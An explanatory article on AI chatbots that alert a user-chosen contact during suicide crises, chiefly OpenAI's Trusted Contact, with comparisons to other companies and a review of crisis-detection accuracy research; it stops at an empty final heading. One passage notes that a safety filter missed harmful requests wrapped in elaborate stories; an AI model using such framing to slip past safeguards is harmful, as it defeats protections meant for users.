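# AI systems that alert a person the user has chosen

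## What it means for an AI to turn to a chosen person

Some AI chatbots respond to signs that a user is in danger by involving another person, usually by pointing the user to a crisis helpline. A newer approach is to contact a friend, relative or anyone else the user chose beforehand. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began offering this to adults in May 2026 as an optional feature called Trusted Contact. China requires companion services, apps in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, to notify a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis. Most of the evidence on such systems concerns suicide risk, but people who work on fraud prevention and overdose response have faced some of the same design problems.

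When an adult tells a chatbot about a suicide plan, the system can keep talking and try to steer the user toward safety. It can also show a helpline number or call an authority, such as an ambulance service or the police. Or it can message a friend whom the user named weeks earlier, when nothing was wrong.

Choosing a person for the AI to alert matters most when nobody else knows what the user has told it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and later died by suicide. Her parents knew that she was sleeping badly and felt anxious, and by Thanksgiving 2024 she had used the word "depression" with them. But she didn't tell them, her therapist or her best friend about the suicidal thoughts, and her messages to ChatGPT reached none of them.

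### Whom to contact, and who does the contacting

Escalation means bringing a human into a situation that the AI has judged dangerous, so a chatbot that only continues the conversation has not escalated, however skilfully it responds. Giving a helpline number, calling an authority and messaging a friend are all escalation, but grouping them together makes it easy to miss that a designer has made two separate decisions.

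One decision is about the recipient. The system can turn to a chosen contact, which is any person a user has named for this purpose, or it can turn to a helpline, clinician, emergency service or police force, which is institutional escalation. The other decision is about who acts. A suggestion is advice to the user to contact someone, and it leaves the act to the user. An alert is a message that the system itself sends to another person about the user. ("The system" here includes any staff who run it, so a message that an employee approves still counts as an alert.)

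| | Suggestion: the user makes contact | Alert: the system makes contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen contact** | The chatbot urges the user to text a friend and offers an opening line | The friend receives a message asking them to check in |
| **Institution** | The screen shows a helpline number | The company passes the case to an emergency service or the police |

The bottom left of the table is the most familiar case. Anthropic, for instance, shows users of its chatbot Claude a banner with crisis resources from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines and services across more than 170 countries. Companies have been more cautious about the bottom right. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to law enforcement, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

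Trusted Contact uses both cells of the top row. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT first encourages the user to reach out to the contact, and that an alert follows only if a trained human reviewer reads the flagged conversation and confirms a serious concern.

A helpline banner and an alert to a friend differ in both recipient and method, so comparing them cannot show which made the difference. Comparing a chatbot's suggestions to contact different people holds the method fixed. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Respondents who more often had a chatbot suggest a friend, family member or peer were also more likely to say that they had contacted a trusted person. Suggestions of professional or crisis support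 showed no detectable association with contacting a trusted person or a professional. However, the data are self-reported and come from a single survey, and people with a close friend may simply be more likely both to have a chatbot suggest talking to that friend and to do so.

A suggestion fails when the user ignores it, and nobody else learns that it failed. An alert bypasses the user's reluctance in the moment, but it discloses something the user may have told no one.

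### How many people this concerns

Nearly every discussion of scale draws on an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that, in any given week, 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that this percentage came to 1.2 million people.

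The 0.15% figure is now more than a year old, but writers still cite it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), from September, used the 2025 data for its own estimate of more than a million weekly users, and Varadarajan and colleagues cited the same percentage in November. The number of ChatGPT users has changed considerably, however. By early December 2026 it had passed 1.2 billion a week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.8 million people a week now fall within it.

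The estimated rate may well have changed. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can shift the result significantly, and that later measurements might not be comparable. The estimate includes only users whose conversations contain explicit signs, so it leaves out people in danger who only hint at it. A separate estimate, that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, does include hints, but it counts messages rather than people. The same person can be counted in more than one week, so multiplying the weekly figure would not give a yearly total. OpenAI also did not break the estimate down by age, although Trusted Contact is only for adults.

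The figure is therefore only accurate to an order of magnitude, but that is enough to show the size of the task. If one in a hundred of those 1.8 million people had named a contact, an alert might need to be considered for about 18,000 users a week. The true share is not public. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers.

### What it means for a detector to be accurate

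Software has to identify these conversations before anyone can act on them, and its accuracy can be measured in several ways. Sensitivity is the share of real crises that the detector flags, and a person in danger depends on it. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the detector correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real crises, so a friend who receives an alert needs it to judge how likely it is that something is really wrong.

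A detector can have high sensitivity and specificity and still send that friend mostly false alarms, because crises are rare. Harmless conversations so outnumber dangerous ones that wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of them can produce more false flags than there are real crises. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening. When a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. (OpenAI calls sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".) A stricter threshold for flagging spares friends some false alarms but misses more people in crisis. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

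Human review partly eases this trade-off. Reviewers can discard false flags before an alert goes out, which raises the positive predictive value of the alerts that friends receive, but they can't improve sensitivity because they never see the conversations that the software didn't flag.

How much error is tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. A novelist who is wrongly flagged while drafting a grim chapter can scroll past a helpline banner. If the flag instead sends an alert to the novelist's sister, she believes something frightening and untrue, and the novelist has to explain the mistake to her.

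### Who counts as a chosen contact

A person becomes a chosen contact because the user names them. This distinguishes them from others who might seem similar, such as next of kin, who hold their position through blood or marriage. A hospital will often turn to next of kin without asking what the patient would prefer. A chosen contact may be a husband or a mother, but a user who has not spoken to their family in years can name a flatmate, and the AI will then alert the flatmate instead of the family.

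Parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's differ from other contacts because they have authority over the user. OpenAI lets these parents set quiet hours, control some other settings and get a warning in certain high-risk situations. An adult user's contact only gets a notification.

Peer support is help from someone with similar experience of illness or crisis, who need not know the person beforehand. A chosen contact may have no such experience, but the two kinds of support can work together. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside heads Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention non-profit that runs peer groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. She told NPR that in focus groups in 2026, members, who already had peer support, asked for a way to name somebody in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", whom they could reach when the thoughts became overwhelming.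 As Whiteside pointed out, these members had already learned what other people can do for them in a crisis, so their enthusiasm may not carry over to someone who has never told anyone about such thoughts.

### The case for a chosen person, and the case against

A friend already has a relationship with the user, which a helpline worker has to build from nothing. The friend may know about the divorce or the lost job, can visit, and will still be there next week. The user has also had a say in who finds out. A friend cannot detain anyone, which matters to people who keep quiet for fear of police or hospital. Among Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents, 21.3% turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. But a frightened friend can still phone the police, so an alert leaves that decision to the friend.

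The most serious doubt, to my reading of the evidence's logic, is whether the people at highest risk will name anybody.

Suicide researchers link the desire to die to perceived burdensomeness, the belief that others would be better off without oneself. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% of respondents turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person, the most common reason given. Only 40.1% said that they had no one they trusted to talk to, so many had someone but held back. An alert could reach that person for them, but only if they had overcome the same reluctance long enough to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never opened up to anyone may resist a chatbot's nudge to sign up. She also doubted that a bot could replace a trained clinician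 in helping a patient work out who the contacts should be. Even so, she saw the feature as another opportunity for human support.

People at higher risk of suicide also seem to want outside help less. Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over continued engagement. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. Respondents were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The score combines helpline numbers with handoffs, so it doesn't establish how people would feel about a message to a friend they had chosen.

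Most friends have no training in what to say to a suicidal person. They also sleep, travel and leave their phones on silent, while the 988 Lifeline in the United States is available at all hours. Some users will have named the wrong person. In a relationship of coercive control, a pattern of domination through monitoring, threats and isolation, the partner may have insisted on being the contact, or may be the only person the user has left to name. An alert then tells the abuser that the user is especially vulnerable.

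## How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works, step by step

How much a chosen contact can help or harm depends partly on when the contact gets an alert and how much say the user has before then. Dana, an imaginary ChatGPT user, has had suicidal thoughts before and would want her brother Luis to know if they came back.

### Naming a contact and waiting for an answer

Dana opens ChatGPT's settings, enters Luis's name and email address, adds his phone number if she wants to, ticks a consent box and saves. She can name only one person, who must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea). OpenAI's help page *Adding and managing a trusted contact* offers advice on whom to pick, along with sample sentences for raising the subject with that person beforehand. OpenAI recommends this conversation but doesn't require it, so Luis may first learn of the plan from the invitation.

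The invitation reaches him by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It gives Dana's name and contact details and explains the role. He doesn't need a ChatGPT account to accept. He has one week to do so, and the feature stays off until he does.

This delay matters most for people who sign up when they are already in trouble. NPR's reporter, an existing user, had never seen a prompt to set up the feature, but an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who writes about suicidal thoughts. If a woman accepts that suggestion on a bad night and invites her brother, he may not open the invitation for days, though it might still prompt him to call her. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

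If Luis declines or doesn't respond within the week, Dana gets a notice that he can't be her trusted contact at this time and a prompt to choose someone else. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, this can happen for various reasons. The vague notice spares Luis an awkward explanation, but Dana can't tell whether he refused or the invitation email went to spam. Someone who already thinks of herself as a burden may assume he refused.

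If Luis actively declines, though, Dana can never invite him again. This protects people from repeated requests, but if Luis declines because he thinks the message is a scam, he can't correct the mistake by asking her to resend it. OpenAI applies the rule only to active refusals, so Dana can apparently invite him again if the invitation expires.

### From a flagged conversation to an alert

Suppose Luis accepts, and four months later OpenAI's automated monitoring flags one of Dana's conversations as talk of suicide that may signal a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then warns her that it may notify Luis, encourages her to contact him herself, and offers conversation starters. If she does contact him, he hears it from her first, which may be easier on both of them. But OpenAI doesn't describe any way for her to report that she has reached him, so he may still get the alert.

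ChatGPT warns the user before anyone reviews the conversation. OpenAI's main help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says there is never a human review or an alert without this warning. Dana therefore never has to wonder whether Luis has been alerted without her knowledge. But she also gets the warning when the software flags her conversation by mistake, so by the time reviewers discard the flag, she has already read that ChatGPT might message her brother.

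A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. When OpenAI announced the feature, it said it strives to do this in under an hour. Its help pages on Trusted Contact don't repeat the figure, so it's safer to treat it as an aim than a promise. An hour is fast for reading and judging a private conversation, but slow for someone who is about to act. The target also covers only the review, not the time it takes Luis to see the alert on his phone.

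The reviewers send the alert if they determine that the conversation "may indicate" a serious safety situation, which is a fairly low threshold. Luis then receives a short message that suicide came up in a concerning way, with a request to check in on Dana. The message doesn't include any excerpts from her chats.

If the reviewers find no serious concern, ChatGPT doesn't notify Luis. Dana may not learn the decision either way, because the help pages don't mention a follow-up message to her. She has read that ChatGPT might notify her brother, and she may have to infer from his behaviour whether it did.

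OpenAI's role seems to end once it sends the message. Its documentation doesn't describe asking Luis to confirm that he received it, or having ChatGPT try a second person if he is on a plane. Any further step is up to him. *Being someone's trusted contact* advises a contact who can't reach the user to try another channel, to consider asking someone else she trusts to check on her, and to call emergency services if she may be in immediate danger.

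### Whether the user can stop the alert

Dana has just read the warning and doesn't want Luis to know. OpenAI's help pages don't describe a cancel button or any way for her to tell the reviewers that she was quoting a song.

Dana can remove Luis as her contact in settings at any time. OpenAI doesn't say whether this stops an alert that is already under review. If it does, Dana could block the alert by removing Luis before the review ends, though few users would think of it. Otherwise, Luis could get an alert about someone who has just removed him. Either way, ChatGPT notifies him of the removal.

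The people most determined to die would presumably be among the first to press a cancel button, which is a reasonable argument for leaving it out. But users who are safe would press it too, as would those who have realised that their contact is the wrong person to tell. Letting Dana send the reviewers a short explanation would catch some of these cases without giving her a veto. OpenAI should at least say what removing a contact does to a pending alert, because users need to know that when they sign up.

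Luis can also withdraw, but not as quickly. OpenAI announced that contacts could remove themselves at any time through the help centre. In practice, Luis has to write to OpenAI's support staff, giving the email address or phone number that received the invitation, and removal may take up to a week. An alert could presumably still reach him during that time.

To update Luis's phone number, Dana has to remove him and add him again. This sends him a new invitation that expires after a week, and the feature is off until he accepts it. If she forgets to tell him about the change, she may believe for months that she still has a contact, although OpenAI does notify her if the invitation expires.

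### Where the feature does not reach

Trusted Contact is available in most countries and territories, but only in personal accounts. It does not cover the shared workspaces OpenAI sells to companies and universities. If a student confides in ChatGPT through a university account, the feature does not apply, even if she has named a contact in her personal account.

OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR in September 2026 that Trusted Contact wasn't available in ChatGPT's voice mode and that the company was working on it. It's unclear from NPR's report whether the monitoring doesn't cover spoken conversations or users just can't set up a contact by voice. Until OpenAI clarifies this, people who prefer to talk aloud can't count on an alert.

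OpenAI tells users not to rely on Trusted Contact alone. It says the feature can't take the place of emergency services, crisis responders or mental health treatment. The warning is partly legal caution, but it also fits a design that depends on a single contact and a review of uncertain length.

### "Self-harm" in May, "suicide" by June

OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that an alert may follow when a user talks about self-harm in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. By early June, its main help page described the trigger as talk of suicide, and the sample message to the contact also used the word "suicide".

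The two terms don't cover the same people. Self-harm includes injuring oneself without any wish to die, such as cutting to relieve distress. Under the May wording, an adult who described doing this could have triggered an alert if the reviewers thought it serious enough, but the help page, read literally, excludes that person.

OpenAI may simply have chosen a plainer word, and the reviewers may apply the same standard as before. Its advice to contacts still includes sample questions about both hurting oneself and ending one's life. But some evidence suggests that the distinction is deliberate. In late October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* described alerts to parents of teenagers as covering a "serious self-harm concern". The same page used a narrower term for adults, describing Trusted Contact as covering a safety concern "involving suicide".

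A narrower trigger would produce fewer alerts and let adults who injure themselves without suicidal intent keep that private, but they would also miss a check-in from a friend, which some of them may have signed up for. To the contact, "suicide" conveys the danger more clearly than "self-harm", but it would frighten them needlessly if the reviewers had been worried about cutting. Someone who wants a contact to hear about self-harm in general can't be sure that Trusted Contact will send an alert.

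Little else in OpenAI's public description has changed. By June the help page had added WhatsApp to the channels listed in the announcement. By late August users could also ask ChatGPT to check their contact's status, although its voice mode at first failed to recognise the feature when an NPR producer asked about it in September. The late October version of the help page still limits users to one contact.

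### The parental alerts that came first

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was already considering letting people opt in to having ChatGPT contact someone they had chosen in severe cases. It was also exploring whether teenagers could name their own emergency contact, with parental oversight.

OpenAI first launched an alert to parents. Its *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the September announcement of parental controls, describes much of the process that Trusted Contact later adopted. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. If software detects that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, and argued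 that this was better than staying silent.

These alerts now cover more than the adult version does. In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. By late October, it was also alerting them to signs of disordered eating that reviewers judged a possible health concern. Reviewers check the self-harm and eating cases before OpenAI alerts a parent, but OpenAI says the process for account bans may differ.

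The teenager has less control than Dana in some ways. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, and OpenAI's description of them doesn't mention the warning that an adult gets before human review. But the teenager can end the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts. Although the parent gets a notice, a determined 16-year-old is about as free to leave as an adult who removes a contact.

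When ChatGPT identifies a user linked to a parent as 18 or older, the link ends and the parent stops receiving alerts. OpenAI notifies both of them, but the parent doesn't automatically become a Trusted Contact. The new adult has to add the parent, who then has to accept. In South Korea, where Trusted Contact starts at 19, the published ages appear to leave 18-year-olds with neither parental alerts nor Trusted Contact.

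### What other companies do

Meta has gone furthest in the same direction, though only for teenagers. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive an alert if their child's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Meta launched the alerts in July 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. People review every chat the software flags. If a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta still alerts the parent and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms.

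Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone, adult or teenager, is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. For adults, this differs from OpenAI's approach because first responders may visit the user, rather than a trusted contact, such as a brother, calling them.

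Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, lets young users choose who gets a weekly report on their activity, but the report isn't triggered by a crisis. In December 2024 the company said it would show a pop-up with a suicide lifeline in some cases when it detects references to suicide or self-harm, as Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported. The weekly email to parents followed in March 2025, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The teenager names the adults who get it, according to Character.AI's safety text from May 2026, as copied by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' policy documents. The report may show a parent that a child is spending a lot of time on the app, but it's a poor way to learn about a sudden crisis. It also matters less than it did, because Character.AI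 planned to bar under-18s from its chatbots by late November 2025, as KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported.

Google, Anthropic and Microsoft mainly point users to helplines. In April 2026, Google added a card to its Gemini chatbot that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis hotline in one click. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the card stays on screen once the user has engaged with it. CTV News noted that Google was then facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a user's suicide. Microsoft (2026) says Copilot disengages from a conversation and shows crisis resources when it detects suicidal or self-harm intent.

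Anthropic's approach comes closest to involving a chosen person without alerting them. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that can lead users to a safety plan as well as a helpline. The plan is a short personal guide that the user writes in about five minutes with a tool from Koko, a mental health non-profit. It lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to reach out to. Koko doesn't see the user's conversations with Claude, and the user decides whether to act on the plan. A Claude user can write down her brother's name, as Dana did, but he will only find out if she calls him.

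Trusted Contact is the only arrangement in the table that sends a crisis alert to someone an adult user has chosen. The companies designed all of these arrangements themselves, unlike the alerts that China requires companion services to send.

| Feature | Whom the company informs | Who picks that person | What prompts the message | Human review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, adults (OpenAI) | One chosen contact | The user, with the contact's agreement | Talk of suicide that signals a serious safety concern | Yes |
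| ChatGPT, linked teenagers (OpenAI) | The linked parent or guardian | Parent and teenager link accounts | Self-harm, disordered eating, or a ban over violence | Yes for self-harm and eating; may differ for bans |
| Meta AI, supervised teenagers (Meta) | The supervising parent | Follows from Instagram supervision | Signs of suicide or self-harm risk, including ambiguous ones | Yes |
| Character.AI's report for parents (ConductAtlas) | Adults who get a weekly activity report | The teenager | The weekly schedule, not a crisis | Not applicable |
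| Gemini's hotline card (Tolomia) | Nobody; the user contacts a hotline | Not applicable | Signs of a suicide or self-harm crisis | Not applicable |
| Claude's banner and safety plan (Anthropic) | Nobody; the user contacts a helpline or people in the plan | The user, for the plan | Signs of distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Not applicable |
| Copilot's crisis response (Microsoft) | Nobody; the user contacts a crisis service | Not applicable | Signs of suicidal or self-harm intent | Not applicable |

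## Detecting a crisis and deciding whether to send an alert

ChatGPT's software flags conversations before a person reviews any of them, because nobody could read hundreds of millions of chats. A typical detector scores each conversation and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more people who only hint at suicide, but also flags more people who are quoting song lyrics. A better detector can reduce both missed crises and false alarms, but with any given detector, the company has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

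Companies also make this choice when they pick a model, perhaps without noticing. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2% of them, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. All three agreed on 93% of the items, so they mostly recognised the same crises. But a company using Claude would have sent its reviewers about 50% more cases than one using GPT-5.

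Models can disagree widely with professionals about which messages signal a crisis. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) tested models on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of 600 dialogues that GPT-5 wrote from real Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals labelled the dialogues message by message. One open model, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged 24.5% of the messages that the professionals had left unlabelled. Another, gpt-oss-20b, erred the other way and failed to match 447 of the 713 crisis labels.

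### The Sona study

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports what happened when a detector and human responders worked together on live users of Sona, a well-being chatbot that people can talk or type to. Sona's alerts go to the company's own clinical team instead of a friend, but the detection problem is the same.

The researchers recruited US adults online in two groups. In April 2026, 624 people filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire whose ninth item asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Any answer above "not at all" alerted the clinicians, and 81 people (13%) gave one. In July the researchers recruited 650 others, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and also monitored their chats. After each conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 read the whole transcript and raised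 an alert if the transcript contained evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. A clinician then tried to reach the person and ask a short set of screening questions about suicide.

Over 30 days, the July group generated 284 alerts about 172 people. Only 50 of the alerts came from conversations, and the rest from the questionnaire. Clinicians first tried to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average, but they reached only 73 of the 172 people. They were on duty 24 hours a day on weekdays and off duty at weekends, when eight of the 50 conversation alerts arrived.

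Clinicians completed 71 screenings. Thirty (42%) were negative, and another 40 found recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but no current suicidal thoughts. A negative screening doesn't necessarily mean the alert was a false alarm, because the questions in the questionnaire and the screening differ, and some people may deny suicidal thoughts to a stranger on the phone.

The one remaining participant, the study's only acute case, described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans by text message. The clinician tried to reach the emergency contact the participant had named at enrolment, but couldn't get through. The county crisis service then arranged a police visit. The participant told the police they had no intent to die, and was not taken to hospital.

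Sona's accuracy figures come from a separate test without participants, in which the researchers ran the same classifier on CRADLE-Dialogue. It flagged all 58 dialogues in which someone was actively suicidal, meaning they expressed intent, a method or preparation. It also mistakenly flagged 2 of the 309 comparison dialogues. This gives a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%) and a specificity of 99.4% (97.7% to 99.8%).

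However, the comparison dialogues excluded anything with an ambiguous early sign or another ongoing crisis. The other 233 of the 600 dialogues were in neither group, and they include people who wished they were dead but had no plan, whose cases are the hardest to classify. The live study doesn't fill this gap, because clinicians looked for missed cases only in the chats of people who had already triggered an alert. They found none there, but nobody checked the other participants' chats, so the share of crises that Sona missed in real use is unknown.

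The researchers also interviewed seven people who had triggered alerts. Before the screening, the app had told everyone that a member of the clinical team would contact them if their answers raised safety concerns. Several were still surprised to be contacted, including some who remembered the notice. One hadn't expected "any physical backing behind the software". Another was uneasy about giving emergency contact numbers to someone who "called me out of the blue". A third had only been talking about the past, but still found the call "a little heartwarming".

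Most of the seven participants welcomed the contact, but all of them had answered the clinician and then agreed to an hour-long interview. People who ignored the calls may have felt differently. Naming a friend is probably more memorable than reading a notice, so a Trusted Contact user might be less surprised than these participants were. But someone who signed up months ago may still not expect the alert.

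### How many flags would be real

A detector with Sona's rates sounds almost perfect, but positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of users who are really in crisis:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them are in crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A detector with Sona's rates would flag all 1,500 people in crisis. It would also flag 2 in every 309 of the other 998,500, or about 6,460 people. About 19% of the people flagged would be in crisis.

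If reviewers then keep 95% of the true flags and reject 95% of the false ones, they pass on 1,425 real cases and about 320 false ones, so about 82% of the alerts are real. They also reject the flags for 75 people who were in crisis.

| Illustration, per 1,000,000 users | Real crises passed on | False flags passed on | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, at Sona's benchmark rates | 1,500 | about 6,460 | about 19% |
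| The same software, with reviewers who are right 95% of the time | 1,425 | about 320 | about 82% |
| The same software, with reviewers who are right 86% of the time | 1,290 | about 900 | about 59% |
| Software with a tenth as many false flags, no review | 1,500 | about 650 | about 70% |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate Trusted Contact's accuracy. Sona's two errors in 309 dialogues are too few to estimate its specificity precisely. Varying only the specificity across its confidence interval gives a range of 6% to 43% for the 19% figure.

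Sona's rates may also not transfer to a general chatbot. The comparison dialogues came from posts in forums about mental health and abuse, and many described a past crisis, whereas most harmless ChatGPT conversations are about recipes, spreadsheets and the like. Those should be easier to classify, which would make the real figure better than 19%. But the calculation counts each user once, and a detector has thirty chances to make a mistake about someone who has thirty chats in a week.

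Sensitivity is probably lower in real use. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of them work. A language model picked out 800 sessions that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had flagged 456 of these, and clinicians who reviewed the rest found 80 real cases. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier had caught only about 85% of the real cases in this pool. Some of the missed cases were mild, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. But in a system where only the classifier can trigger an alert, the user's chosen contact would not have been alerted to any of the 80.

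### What a human reviewer adds

Reviewers may not be able to reach 95% accuracy. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians, some still in training, rated transcripts of simulated mental health conversations. Any two of them gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, the lowest agreement for any of the four risks they rated. They agreed more often, 81.7% of the time, on simpler questions about identifying the risk. A reviewer deciding whether to message someone's brother has to identify the risk and judge its severity, because the decision depends on whether the danger is serious enough.

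People may not be better than software at spotting suicidal statements either. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, hid statements with and without suicidal thoughts in long transcripts, and gave the same task to 49 language models and eight clinicians. The models got worse as the conversations grew longer, and the clinicians didn't. But after 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians, whose average F1 was 0.86. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.)

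A second model could therefore do some of the reviewer's work. In Ash, a fast detector already flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks the flags. This is cheap and quick, and no stranger reads the chat. But two models may make the same mistakes, and then the second check would catch few of them. A person is more likely to make different mistakes, and can be held responsible for the decision. Since nobody can take back an alert once a friend has read it, a human check still seems worth the delay.

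Reviewing flags also takes a lot of work. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had named a contact, the rates in the example would produce about 95,000 flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 200 people working full time. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so either its software raises far fewer false flags than in the example or far fewer people have signed up. If four flags in five were false, reviewers might also get used to dismissing them. Byun and colleagues warn of this effect, called alert fatigue.

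### Fiction, jokes and other hard cases

Fiction can cause both false alerts and missed crises. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a filter for unsafe requests to chatbots. The filter wrongly flagged some harmless text because it contained trigger words, and it missed some harmful requests placed inside elaborate stories. Most of these messages did not come from people in distress, but a crisis detector could make similar errors. It could flag a novelist's grim chapter for its trigger words, or miss a user's plan to harm herself because she attributes it to a character.

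A current language model should have no trouble recognizing "I'll kill myself if this printer jams again" as exaggeration, though a keyword filter might flag it as a crisis. A user who jokes about suicide every night is harder to judge, because joking may be the only way she can bring it up.

Researchers have a fairly clear rule for questions about someone else. In *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), the set of Reddit posts behind the later dialogues, annotators labelled only what the poster had experienced and ignored remarks about friends. A mother who asks how to help her suicidal son shouldn't trigger an alert to the sister she chose as her contact. But some people write about "a friend" when they mean themselves, and a reviewer may be unable to tell from the text alone.

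An alert system also needs a rule for past crises. Under the written criteria in *Beyond Simulations*, recent self-harm that is getting more frequent or severe justifies a flag, but old self-harm that the user reports managing does not.

Indirect signs are harder still to detect. In the CRADLE dialogues, the best models were reasonably good at recognising that a conversation contained a crisis but much worse at finding the message where the crisis first appeared. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the strongest at both, had an F1 score of 0.70 for whole dialogues and 0.57 for exact messages. One Ash user had agreed a private code with the chatbot in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier didn't flag the messages. The chatbot, which had the explanation of the code, interpreted them correctly and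 offered crisis resources.

A detector needs a record of earlier chats to notice signs spread over several weeks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's internal tests on suicide and self-harm across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39%. But the tests measured ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitoring behind Trusted Contact uses the summaries.

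Sona's classifier also receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it can't raise an alert without some evidence in the current one. This prevents alerts about a worry that has passed. It also means that five conversations, none alarming on its own but each slightly bleaker than the one before, might never trigger an alert.

Software can sometimes resolve the doubt by asking the user. Sona's instructions are to ask directly about safety when several indirect signs occur together, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions. This could also help with the novelist, who can answer that it's for a book. Chatbots vary widely in how well they do this. Vowels and colleagues tested how well 125 model configurations explored a simulated patient's risk, and the scores ranged from 22 to 93 out of 100, although nearly all the configurations did very well on clinical judgement.

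Other languages have been studied less. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide helpline. Their main Arabic model found 12 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set, and a different model, working from English translations of the same calls, found 16. The difference is too small to show that translation helps, but it suggests that translating first does little harm. Without training on the transcripts, the Arabic model found none of the 18, so a company can't assume that a detector will work in a language just because the chatbot does. People who call a suicide helpline may also speak more openly about suicide than people chatting to an AI.

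### Judging intermediate risk

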